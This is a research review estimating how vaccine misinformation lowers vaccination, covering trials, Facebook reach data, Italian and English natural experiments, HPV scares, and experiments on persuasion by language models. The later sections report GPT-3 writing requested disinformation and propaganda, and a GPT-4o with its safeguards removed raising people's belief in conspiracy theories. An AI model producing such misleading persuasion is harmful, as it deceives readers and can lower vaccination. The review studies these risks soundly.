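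Opinions may still have a strong influence on uptake. Reminders work because most people are already willing to vaccinate, so a reminder is unlikely to get someone vaccinated if misinformation has turned them against the vaccine. Many education campaigns failed to raise uptake, but they may have barely changed opinions, in which case their failure doesn't show how much opinions matter. Brewer and colleagues themselves describe the direct effect of greater confidence on uptake as unknown.

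Research on conspiracy beliefs has a similar gap. Van der Linden and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found small effects of such beliefs on behaviour. One of them also found that people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Some people may therefore skip a vaccine first, perhaps for practical reasons, and later adopt a belief that justifies doing so. If researchers surveyed them only once, the belief would look like the cause.

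### A worked example

In the imaginary experiment from the start of this report, 48% of people who read a false article said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine, compared with 54% of people who read nothing. If willingness follows a bell curve, this 6-point difference equals about d = 0.15. In Webb and Sheeran's averages, the change in behaviour (d = 0.36) was 55% of the change in intention (d = 0.66). At that ratio, the effect on uptake would be about d = 0.08.

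The effect on vaccinations depends on how many people would otherwise have got the vaccine. If 70% would have, a fall of d = 0.08 reduces uptake to 67.1%, which means 29 fewer people get vaccinated for every 1,000 who read the article. The 6-point fall in firm acceptance thus corresponds to a 2.9-point fall in uptake. The table repeats the calculation with other shares, and for a vaccine that 95% of people would otherwise have had.

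| Share of the change in intention that carries over | Fewer vaccinated per 1,000 readers, if 70% would otherwise get the vaccine | Fewer vaccinated per 1,000 readers, if 95% would |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 54 | 17 |
| 55% (Webb and Sheeran's 47 experiments) | 29 | 9 |
| 33% (experiments on physical activity) | 18 | 5 |
| 27% (after allowing for other ways the programmes worked) | 14 | 4 |

The example assumes that the article lowers intention by 6 points. That is about what Loomba and colleagues found with five posts, and more than the later trials found for vaccines that were already available. The example also assumes that weakening an intention affects behaviour as much as strengthening it does, and that results for other behaviours, such as exercise, apply to vaccination. The percentages that carry over already allow for some fading, because the experiments measured behaviour later.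 But people in those experiments took part in programmes meant to change their behaviour, and the effect of one article may fade faster, so the lower rows seem more plausible for a single exposure. No trial has tested this directly.

A small fall in vaccination can still matter when uptake is high. If 95% of readers would otherwise get a vaccine, 9 fewer vaccinations per 1,000 readers would raise the number unvaccinated from 50 to 59, an increase of almost a fifth. Brewer and colleagues note that stopping a disease from spreading typically requires vaccinating 80% to 90% of the population, so the number of extra cases of disease would depend on how close a community was to that threshold.

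These figures are for people who read the article. If one person in ten reads it, and the readers don't influence anyone else, the fall in uptake across the whole population is a tenth as large.

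## Estimates from Facebook exposure, vaccination records and surveys

To estimate how many vaccinations a false claim prevents across a country, researchers need to know how many people see it and how it affects them. They have used Facebook's data on views, vaccination records from places where a scare spread, and opinion surveys. This evidence is closer to everyday life than the trials are, but nobody randomly assigned people to see the claims, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

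### Persuasive effect times reach

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined survey experiments with Facebook's figures in a paper in *Science*. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the experiments, which had 18,725 participants in total. In one, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered their intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average.

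The earlier trials of single headlines found no such fall, but they were too small to detect one of this size. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 30, for example, 1.5 points would be a Cohen's d of 0.05. The result also weakens the case for the pattern in those trials, where intent fell only for vaccines that people could not yet get. Some participants here had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, and the effect did not differ significantly between them and the rest.

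The effect varied substantially from one piece of misinformation to another. To find out why, Allen, Watts and Rand showed 10,122 other Americans articles from a set of 90 that Facebook users had shared widely. A separate group rated the headlines on how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, which political party they favoured, and whether they suggested the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a fall in intent. False headlines tended to lower intent more than true ones, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how harmful each headline made the vaccine seem. Whether a headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site also made no significant difference.

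The researchers define the impact of a story as its persuasive effect multiplied by its reach. The total impact is the sum over all stories:

I = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p is the average change in intent, in percentage points, among people who see a story, and r is the number of people who see it. Dividing I by the number of users gives the average change per user. If a false story lowers intent by 1.5 points and 1% of users see it, the average across all users falls by 0.015 points. A story that lowers intent by only 0.5 points but reaches 20% of users lowers the average by 0.1 points, nearly seven times as much.

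To estimate reach, Allen, Watts and Rand used a dataset that Facebook had released to researchers. It contained 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines from January to March 2021, each publicly shared more than 100 times. The links received 2.7 billion views, or nearly 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million US users. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, which is 0.3% of the total and about one view for every 27 users.

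The 13,206 headlines were too many to test in an experiment, so the researchers used people's ratings and language-processing software to predict each link's effect from the results for the 130 headlines they had tested. They then weighted each prediction by the link's views (MIT Sloan, *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*, 2024).

By this estimate, flagged misinformation lowered intent by 0.05 points per US user. Vaccine-sceptical links that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered it by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, adds that flagged links were more persuasive when people saw them. The formula implies that each view of a flagged link lowered intent by roughly 1.3 points, because 8.7 million views lowered the average of 233 million users by 0.05 points. This is close to the 1.5 points in the experiment.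 Unflagged sceptical links had a weaker effect per view but received hundreds of millions of views. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination had 54.9 million, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

The 46-fold difference in harm between unflagged and flagged links is not a difference between true and false claims, because fact-checkers cannot check everything and an unflagged link may still be false. Sites with low credibility received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million, and fact-checkers had flagged at most a small part of those views. Van der Linden and colleagues treat the *Chicago Tribune* headline as misleading, so they would count its effect with that of the false claims. Facebook was also deliberately showing flagged links to fewer people. The 0.05 points are therefore the harm that remained after moderation, and flagged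 misinformation might have done considerably more without it.

### From 2.3 points to 3 million vaccinations

Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated if nobody on Facebook had seen the sceptical content. The estimate depends on several assumptions, and Allen calls it "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

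A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users corresponds to about 5.4 million people. For this to result in 3 million missed vaccinations, about 56% of the lost intentions have to lead to one. That share is close to the 55% in Webb and Sheeran's averages and well above the more cautious 33% and 27%.

The calculation also assumes that a view on Facebook has the same effect as a view in the experiment. Participants in the experiment looked at one post and then answered questions about vaccines, while Facebook users may scroll past a headline in a second. Walsh reports in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news* that more than 90% of people on social media read only the headline. Headlines are therefore the right thing to test, but this figure doesn't show how much attention people give them. The table shows how the 3 million figure changes if a view on Facebook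 has only half the effect of a view in the experiment.

| Share of lost intentions that become missed vaccinations | Same effect per view as in the survey | Half the effect per view |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (implied by the estimate) | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 33% | 1.8 million | 0.9 million |
| 27% | 1.4 million | 0.7 million |

Another assumption is that the effects of separate stories add up, which the earlier trials did not test. Views of the stories probably cluster among people who follow sceptical pages, some of whom had already decided against the vaccine, so the stories could not have dissuaded them. The effects would also have to last until people could get vaccinated, because many Americans were not yet eligible in early 2021.

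The predictions add further uncertainty. The researchers made predictions for about 100 times as many headlines as they tested, and an error in the prediction for a very popular link is counted tens of millions of times.

The data cover only links, which lowers the estimate by excluding videos, photos and text posts on Facebook, as well as everything on other platforms. VaccineNation therefore describes the result as a lower bound. This is correct for the amount of content, but the estimate as a whole could still be too high because most of the assumptions above inflate it. The estimate also leaves out any links that made people more willing to vaccinate, so it does not measure the net effect of Facebook's vaccine links.

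Even 3 million people would account for only about 2.5% of the Americans who were unvaccinated one year after the vaccines arrived. Walsh gives a vaccination rate of about 64% at that point, which leaves roughly 120 million people, including young children who were not eligible.

A trial inside people's own feeds would avoid the need to compare surveys with Facebook. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 819 such randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram, with about $40 million of advertising, but the advertisements were meant to increase vaccination. Researchers could hardly justify running such trials with false claims, because they could not be sure of reaching everyone afterwards to correct the claims.

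Other researchers have looked for a link between real exposure and later behaviour. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) adds vaccine hesitancy to a standard epidemic model. In the model, people exposed to anti-vaccine tweets become hesitant at a rate estimated from tweets, vaccinations and COVID-19 cases in US counties. This model fits the data better than simpler ones without hesitancy. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a finding that, in early 2021, the amount of vaccine misinformation a county's Twitter users shared predicted changes in hesitancy there two to six days later. Because the tweets came first, it is less likely that hesitancy caused them. But a news story about side effects could have produced both, with the tweets appearing sooner.

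### A court ruling in Italy

Economists try to solve this problem with natural experiments. They look for something that exposed some people to a claim more than others, for reasons unrelated to their existing views on vaccines.

In March 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, awarded compensation to a family after accepting the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their child's autism. Google searches for "vaccines autism" in Italian rose by 600%. In *Vaccine hesitancy and (fake) news*, Carrieri, Madio and Principe (2019) reasoned that online misinformation about the ruling would reach more parents where more households could get broadband. Broadband availability depended largely on old telephone lines and terrain, which should have little to do with parents' opinions. The study used difference-in-differences to compare vaccination in Italy's 21 regions and autonomous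 provinces before and after the ruling, from 2006 to 2016. Any extra fall in vaccination after the ruling in places with more broadband is the estimated effect, provided the places had followed similar trends before it.

After the ruling, each additional 10 percentage points of broadband coverage was associated with a fall of 1.44 points in MMR vaccination (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.5). As a check, Carrieri and colleagues repeated the analysis 2,000 times with randomly chosen dates and broadband figures. The results averaged about zero, and hardly any were as large as the actual estimate.

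The study covers actual vaccinations rather than intentions, but nobody measured what parents read. The broadband figure counts households that could get a connection, including those that never did. National newspapers such as *La Repubblica* and *Corriere della Sera* also accurately reported that a court had sided with the family. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of false posts from the effects of accurate reports about a mistaken judgment and of the court's authority.

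With only about 215 observations, Carrieri and colleagues allowed for a straight-line trend over time but not for a separate effect of each year. Broadband was spreading across all of Italy, from 15% of households in 2006 to 76% in 2016. If vaccination declined faster and faster after 2012 for some other reason, the analysis could partly attribute that decline to broadband.

The results for other vaccines add to this doubt. Polio vaccination fell by 1.23 points per 10 points of broadband, almost as much as MMR, although the ruling did not concern polio. Fear of one vaccine may have spread to the rest, but something else about well-connected regions could also explain the fall. Only vaccination against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a bacterium that can cause meningitis, did not fall significantly. Carrieri and colleagues suggest that this was because the vaccine was only recommended, while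 misinformation focused on compulsory vaccines such as MMR. However, Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti (2022), in *Vax Populi*, describe MMR as only recommended until 2017, which would rule out that explanation.

Giaccherini and colleagues trained software to recognise anti-vaccine tweets written by Italians from 2013 to 2018, and compared the average stance in each municipality with its vaccination records. People who already oppose vaccines will see more posts against them because people choose whom to follow. To account for this, the researchers used posts by the friends of a user's friends, whom the user does not choose directly but whose opinions can still reach the user through the friends in between.

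A rise of 10 percentage points in anti-vaccine stance lowered MMR vaccination by 0.43 points, from an average of 89.5%. It also led to 2.1 more hospital admissions for preventable diseases per 100,000 residents among vulnerable groups, including people too young or too ill to be vaccinated. There was no effect on vaccines that misinformation did not target, so a general change in the municipalities is a less likely explanation than in the study of broadband. The method still fails if a local event, such as a child's illness after a vaccination, influenced parents and the friends of their friends at the same time. An anti-vaccine tweet also need not be false, since it may only express an opinion about compulsory vaccination.

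*Information and Vaccine Hesitancy* (Amaral-Garcia, Nardotto and colleagues, 2024) estimates that internet use lowered vaccination in England from 2000 to 2011, after a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* had falsely linked MMR to autism. An increase of one standard deviation in internet use, about 26 percentage points, lowered vaccination by around 20%. A simple comparison gave the opposite result, with higher vaccination rates in places with more internet use. But people with more education and income got the internet sooner, and they also differ in their attitudes to vaccines. The estimate therefore relies on rainfall, which makes broadband more expensive to provide the following year and should not otherwise affect vaccination.

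That is a very large effect. Internet use rose by about 60 points over the period, yet MMR vaccination was recovering in the later years, when broadband was spreading fast. Either other influences more than offset the internet's effect, or the estimate is too high. The fall was larger in less deprived areas with more skilled workers. This suggests that education does not protect parents from a false claim, and more educated parents may hear of it sooner.

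### Scares about the HPV vaccine

Some of the largest falls in vaccination followed media scares about the HPV vaccine. In Denmark, over 90% of girls born from 1998 to 2000 had at least one dose, compared with 54% of those born in 2003. Suppli, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark*, compared the vaccination records of 243,415 girls with 8,524 news items. Until June 2013, the amount of news coverage had no significant correlation with the number of girls starting vaccination each month. From July 2013 the correlation was −0.52, meaning that fewer girls tended to start vaccination in months with more coverage. The coverage also changed. Of 20 articles the researchers rated for 2012, 19 focused on the vaccine's benefits. By 2015 this had dropped to 6, and 11 focused on possible side effects.

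A correlation of −0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and Suppli and colleagues attribute much of the rest to other factors. The falling uptake may also have caused some of the coverage, because newspapers reported on it and suggested fear of side effects as the cause. There was no unexposed group, since the whole country had the same newspapers and television. *Stronger responders*, another Danish study, found a steeper decline in high-income municipalities, similar to the pattern in England.

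In Japan, uptake of the HPV vaccine fell from 70–80% to less than 1% after a safety scare. Ellingson, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries*, trace the scare to a newspaper story in March 2013 about a girl who had difficulty walking and doing sums after her vaccination. In June the government stopped actively recommending the vaccine, although its own expert committee had found no sign of a safety problem the month before. It did not resume until 2022. The first stories and the government's decision came within three months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall. Danish authorities kept recommending the vaccine throughout, and uptake there fell by about half, to 47% in 2016. The difference suggests that the Japanese government's decision caused much of the fall in Japan, though the two countries differ in many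 other ways.

Ireland is a closer parallel to online misinformation. Parent groups claimed, largely on social media, that the vaccine had serious long-term side effects, at a time when the health service did not use social media to communicate. Uptake fell from above 85% to 55% in 2016. But these groups also helped a national television station make a documentary that aired in December 2015, shortly before many parents withdrew.

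Ellingson and colleagues chose countries where a scare had disrupted vaccination, and they left out the UK because its programme had continued as planned. Their cases therefore show how far uptake can fall, but not how often a scare has this effect. Uptake recovered to 89% in Denmark by 2024 and to 73% in Ireland, after information campaigns in both countries, but only to 39% in Japan.

News coverage can lower uptake even when it is accurate. Italy suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021. Geraci and Mazzarella (2022), in *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy*, compared its use with that of Pfizer's vaccine, which had followed the same trend until then. After the suspension, AstraZeneca vaccinations ended up 60% below the earlier trend. A scare in the news is also larger in scale than a false post, because parents hear about it for weeks from newspapers, television, friends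 and sometimes politicians. The fall in Denmark followed years of such coverage, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a single article.

### People who ask AI about their health

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026. Among those who used AI tools for health information at least once a week, 35% thought the false claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism was "definitely" or "probably" true, compared with 20% of those who never used them for this. Weekly users were also more likely to believe the false claims that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles and that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA. KFF does not report such a link for the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus.

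The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Weekly users made up 20% of the sample, and groups of about that size in the survey have margins of error of around 6 points. The gap also remained significant after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party. KFF's *Poll* (2026), the news release for the survey, also lists insurance status among the adjustments.

Still, the survey does not show that chatbots cause these beliefs. People who already doubt vaccines may turn to a chatbot because they distrust doctors, and others may have no doctor to ask. In an earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, 18% of people who used AI for health information gave the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, and 19% gave the cost of seeing one. Adults without a provider they trust are more likely to believe the autism claim (39%, against 24% of those who have one). People who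 look up health questions every week may also do so on social media. The gap there is even larger, with 37% of weekly users believing the claim, compared with 16% of people who never use social media for health. The adjustments that KFF lists for the link with AI include neither having a trusted provider nor using social media.

KFF also did not ask what answers people got from the chatbots. The weekly users in the comparison could include someone who used a chatbot to plan meals and never mentioned vaccines, or someone who asked about autism, read a correct answer and rejected it.

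Trends over time do not show whether AI use raises belief in false vaccine claims either. KFF found that weekly use of AI for health information rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026. Belief in the autism claim changed little, from 24% in 2023 to 26% in 2026, and belief in the DNA claim fell from 30% to 24% in about a year. Even if weekly use raised belief in the autism claim by the full 15 points, the 7-point rise in weekly use would raise the national figure by only about 1 point, which is less than the survey's 3-point margin of error.

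## Experiments with health and persuasive texts written by language models

Unlike KFF's survey, an experiment could show whether text from a language model makes people less willing to vaccinate. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to read a model's false claims about a vaccine and then measure their intention to get it. As of December 2026, searches of preprint archives, PubMed, the web and news coverage have found no such trial.

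Related work has measured outcomes other than intention to vaccinate. *VaxGuard* (2025) collects vaccine misinformation written by several models and tests whether models can detect it, but does not test its effect on readers. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* randomly assigned people to a misleading article written by a model, but measured how much they relied on it when answering reasoning questions. In Nan's review, the example of AI-written falsehoods affecting behaviour comes from tourism. People's opinions of a destination and their travel plans shifted after ChatGPT gave them incorrect information about it.

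Ethical concerns are one reason for the gap. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, write that for ethical reasons they did not test misinformation. But researchers have run many trials of misinformation written by people, which raise the same concerns, so ethics can't fully explain the gap.

### One-sided summaries of search results

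The closest experiment measured intentions, but not intentions to vaccinate. In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Most of the pages included a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that covered only the harms or only the benefits. The control group saw the same 12 search results without a summary. Participants then rated on a 6-point scale how likely they were to do things such as drink raw milk or eat genetically modified food.

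Summaries of the harms lowered intention by 0.35 points compared with no summary (d = 0.21, 95% interval about 0.15 to 0.55 points). Summaries of the benefits raised it by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant. Every point in the summaries also appeared in the search results, so the summaries changed people's answers through emphasis rather than new information.

The effect is slightly larger than the d of about 0.16 that Loomba and colleagues found with five false posts about COVID-19 vaccines. But people probably hold weaker opinions about sweeteners than about vaccines, and some of the summaries accurately warned against raw milk, which can carry dangerous bacteria. The experiment is therefore evidence that one-sided text from a model can lower people's intentions, but it did not isolate the effect of false text. It also had no summaries written by people, so it can't show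 whether the model's authorship mattered.

Harm summaries significantly lowered intention only among people whose trust in AI was around the middle of the scale or higher. Xu and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the page, so the summaries may have influenced it.

### Judging whether a text is true

Other experiments tested whether people can recognise false text from a model. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023), GPT-3 wrote true and false tweets on 11 subjects, including vaccine safety and the false link between vaccines and autism. The researchers mixed these with real tweets on the same subjects and asked 697 people which were true.

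| Share of tweets that people judged to be true | Tweets by Twitter users | Tweets by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate tweets | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets | 8% | 11% |

People mistook false tweets for true ones slightly more often when GPT-3 had written them. But they were also more likely to believe its accurate tweets, and that difference was four times as large. GPT-3's tweets seem to have been more believable whether or not they were true. Spitale and colleagues suggest this may be because they were easier to read. Overall, people judged 87% of GPT-3's tweets correctly, compared with 82% of those by Twitter users.

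Spitale and colleagues also selected the false tweets for their experiment, using only those in which GPT-3 had produced the disinformation they requested. It did so for 80 of 102 requests (78%).

This experiment did not measure persuasion, because nobody asked participants what they thought before they read the tweets or whether they intended to get vaccinated. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* nevertheless describes GPT-3's disinformation in the experiment as more persuasive than human-written disinformation. Participants knew they had to look for false tweets, which probably made them more careful than they would be on social media. The 3-point difference is an average over all 11 topics, including the claim that the Earth is flat, so it may not apply to vaccines.

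Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, asked 99 Polish students to read, but not take part in, a conversation between a user and an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, wrote three versions of the conversation. One was accurate, one contained unsupported claims, such as that exercise can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression, and one described processes in the body that do not exist.

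Students rated the accurate version's credibility at 5.30 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the version with unsupported claims and 3.36 for the one with invented processes. So they noticed that something was wrong despite GPT-4's fluent style. But the experiment had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the false versions made anyone's beliefs less accurate.

The agreement ratings are also hard to interpret. Students who read about the invented processes rated their agreement with the advice at an average of 4.03 out of 7, but the advice was simply to exercise, so they could sensibly agree with it and still reject the explanation. Students were not significantly less willing to share the false versions than the accurate one, but with 33 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.7 or more.

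### Propaganda by a model and by people

Goldstein and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing people who had read an article with people who had not. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans about the main claims of six propaganda articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US border with Mexico. Several of the claims were false or debatable. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each subject.

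| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's 18 articles | 43.5% |
| One of the 16 GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 21.2 points, which excludes the two articles that did not make the intended claim. The higher figure applies to a campaign in which someone checks each article before publishing it, and the lower one to a campaign that publishes everything.

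Goldstein and colleagues also report that, after they improved their instructions to GPT-3, agreement was 52.7% for its best article on each subject, higher than for the original propaganda. This comparison favours GPT-3 because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best of three articles, and so partly selected articles that had done well by chance, while they had only one original article per subject.

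These effects are several times larger than the 6 points that Loomba and colleagues found for vaccines. Few Americans had probably thought about whether Saudi Arabia would pay for a border wall, but most already have an opinion about vaccines. The survey also measured agreement, not intention. The results are therefore more useful for comparing GPT-3 with human propagandists than for predicting how many people would refuse a vaccine.

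Wack and colleagues likewise found little difference between DC Weekly's older articles and those its operators produced with a language model. They compared only articles about the war in Ukraine, so the site's change in topics could not affect the result.

### Messages in favour of vaccination

Researchers can test accurate messages about vaccines without risking harm to participants, and several have compared such messages written by models with those written by people. In *Working With AI to Persuade*, Karinshak and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. Participants rated these as more effective than messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. However, the researchers selected which of GPT-3's messages to show, so the ratings do not reflect its typical output.

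In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia and colleagues, 2025), 60 people rated messages about the HPV vaccine written by humans or by GPT-4. The messages addressed 17 influences on the decision to vaccinate, such as worry about side effects. People rated GPT-4's messages as significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones for four of the 17. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 17 independent comparisons, so four is some evidence of a real difference, but the evidence is weak because so few people took part.

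Other results favour human experts. In a German study of flu vaccination, people rated medical experts' arguments higher than ChatGPT's without knowing who had written them.

In all these studies, people judged how good a message was, but a good rating does not mean that the message changed anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people rate two messages on a 7-point scale. The 80 who already intend to get the vaccine give the first message a 6 and the second a 5, while the 20 who oppose the vaccine give both a 2. The first message then has a clearly higher average rating (5.2 versus 4.4), even if neither message changed anyone's intention.

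Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that persuasiveness ratings may exaggerate persuasion because people give answers that seem socially acceptable or respond to a hypothetical situation. Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, had people choose the more persuasive of two messages, one of which ChatGPT had revised. One message always wins such a comparison, even if both are ineffective. Ratings could also understate the effect of misinformation, since a reader may consider a false claim badly argued and still feel less sure about the vaccine afterwards.

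In experiments by Bai and colleagues, readers thought the writer of a message was better informed and more logical when the message came from a language model than when it came from a person, although nearly all of them assumed that people had written both kinds. Yet the model's messages did not change their opinions any more than the human ones did.

### Are models more persuasive than human writers?

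Bai and colleagues measured changes of opinion by asking people how much they supported a policy before and after they read a message. They ran three experiments with a total of 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The first two experiments also included messages written by members of the public. In the experiment on smoking, the human writers competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. Control groups read a neutral text, such as one about the history of skiing.

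| Type of message | Rise in support for a smoking ban, compared with neutral text | Rise in support for an assault weapons ban, compared with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.36 points | 2.35 points |
| Written by a model | 3.62 points | 1.81 points |
| Written by a model, then picked by a person from a set of five | 5.04 points | 2.35 points |

Support was measured on a scale from 0 to 100, so all of these effects are small. In the third experiment, which covered four other policies, including a carbon tax, the model's messages raised support by 3.15 points. That experiment did not include messages written by people.

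Messages written by a model and by people did not differ significantly in effect in either experiment. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the human writers an advantage of about 0.3 points (95% interval from 1.3 points in their favour to 0.7 points in the model's favour). The human messages raised support by about 2.7 points on average, so the model's messages may have been anywhere from half as effective to about a quarter more effective. It is fair to call the two about equal, but a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

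Having people select the messages may have helped a little. The model's messages that people had picked raised support by 0.94 points more than its other messages, with an interval from just below zero to 1.88. This tests selection more realistically than the best articles in the propaganda experiment do, because the people had to guess which message would work, as a real campaign would.

The human-written messages came from ordinary people, and professional campaigners might have written more persuasive ones. The messages argued for real policies and were not written to mislead, so the results cannot show whether models and people are equally good at persuading readers of something false.

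Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons of how persuasive models and people are, taken from seven studies, including those led by Bai, Goldstein and Karinshak. On average, the 17,422 participants were no more persuaded by models than by people (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

Results varied considerably between studies. A rough calculation that weights the 12 comparisons equally suggests that the true difference in a new setting could be around 0.25 in favour of either the model or the human writer. That is larger than most effects of vaccine misinformation in the trials of human-written text, so there could still be an important difference for vaccines even though the average is close to zero.

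The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about vaccination intent. Its only vaccine study, by Karinshak and colleagues, measured how effective the messages seemed. Only one of the 12 comparisons measured any kind of intention, among 386 people who read health texts written by GPT-4 or by humans. Hölbling and colleagues cite the study behind that comparison as an example of models failing to outperform human communicators.

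A larger meta-analysis, by Huang and Wang, covers 121 experiments with 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and people did not differ in how much they changed attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. If that also held for vaccines, results on attitudes would overstate the danger of models. But the experiments included AI newscasts and live chats as well as written messages, so the finding may not apply to an article by a language model.

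### Older and newer models

Most of these comparisons tested models that are now outdated. Goldstein, Spitale and Karinshak and their colleagues all used GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and Bai and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results show that these early models could already write text about as persuasive as text by members of the public, and nearly as persuasive as some foreign propaganda, but current models may be more persuasive.

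Bai and colleagues expected their results to hold for later models because GPT-4, given the same instructions, wrote messages with similar language. This is weak evidence, since texts with similar language can differ in how convincing their arguments are. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Early studies collected by Hölbling and colleagues tended to find language models somewhat less persuasive than people, but adding later studies moved the average difference to just above zero, in the models' favor. This shift may be due to better models or to a change in format, since the later studies more often let people converse with the model.

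*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises more recent work. In a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus wrote arguments about as persuasive as those by people, though their persuasiveness depended heavily on the instructions it received. In a later study with 76,977 participants and 19 models, additional training and different instructions raised persuasiveness far more than using a larger model did. A test of a model with its ordinary settings may therefore underestimate how persuasive someone could make it.

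Much of the newer research involves conversations, in which a model can respond to a reader's doubts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that several recent models could raise belief in conspiracy theories through conversation as well as lower it. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages on political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a fixed, generic one.

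Text that people only read may have less room to become more persuasive. When researchers compared texts on the same subject, those written by members of the public competing for a bonus, covert propagandists and early language models had broadly similar effects. This suggests that readers' existing opinions limit how much a single page can persuade them, whoever writes it. If so, one article by a newer model would not lower vaccination intent much more than one by a person. Nobody has tested this with false claims about vaccines, and the comparisons so far include few professional writers and no current models.

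## Experiments in which people converse with a language model

In a conversation, a language model can respond to a person's doubts, whereas someone who doubts an article can only stop reading or read on. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with fixed messages on British political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more in a conversation than with a fixed message, and the newer GPT-4.5 by 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that a fixed message moved opinions by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

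If conversations have the same advantage for false claims about vaccines, experiments with articles underestimate how much a model can lower people's intention to vaccinate. So far, researchers have either had a model argue for false claims without measuring vaccination intent, or measured intent after a model argued truthfully for a vaccine.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to talk to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages over five to ten minutes, and then rated the theory again.

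In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief in the theory rose from about 55 by an average of 13.6 points (95% interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points (95% interval 10.1 to 14.1) when the model argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so the model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them.

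Large changes in belief were more common among people who heard arguments against the theory, a difference the averages don't show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of them, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading conversations more often made people slightly more inclined to believe a theory than convinced them of it.

Costello and colleagues also report the rise as g = 1.19, much larger than the average of 0.24 that Schmid and Bauer found for health misinformation. The same rise gives a larger g when people's initial ratings are less spread out, and here the spread was only about 11 points because everyone started near the middle of the scale. With a spread of 30 points, as there might be in a group that included firm believers and firm sceptics, g would be about 0.45.

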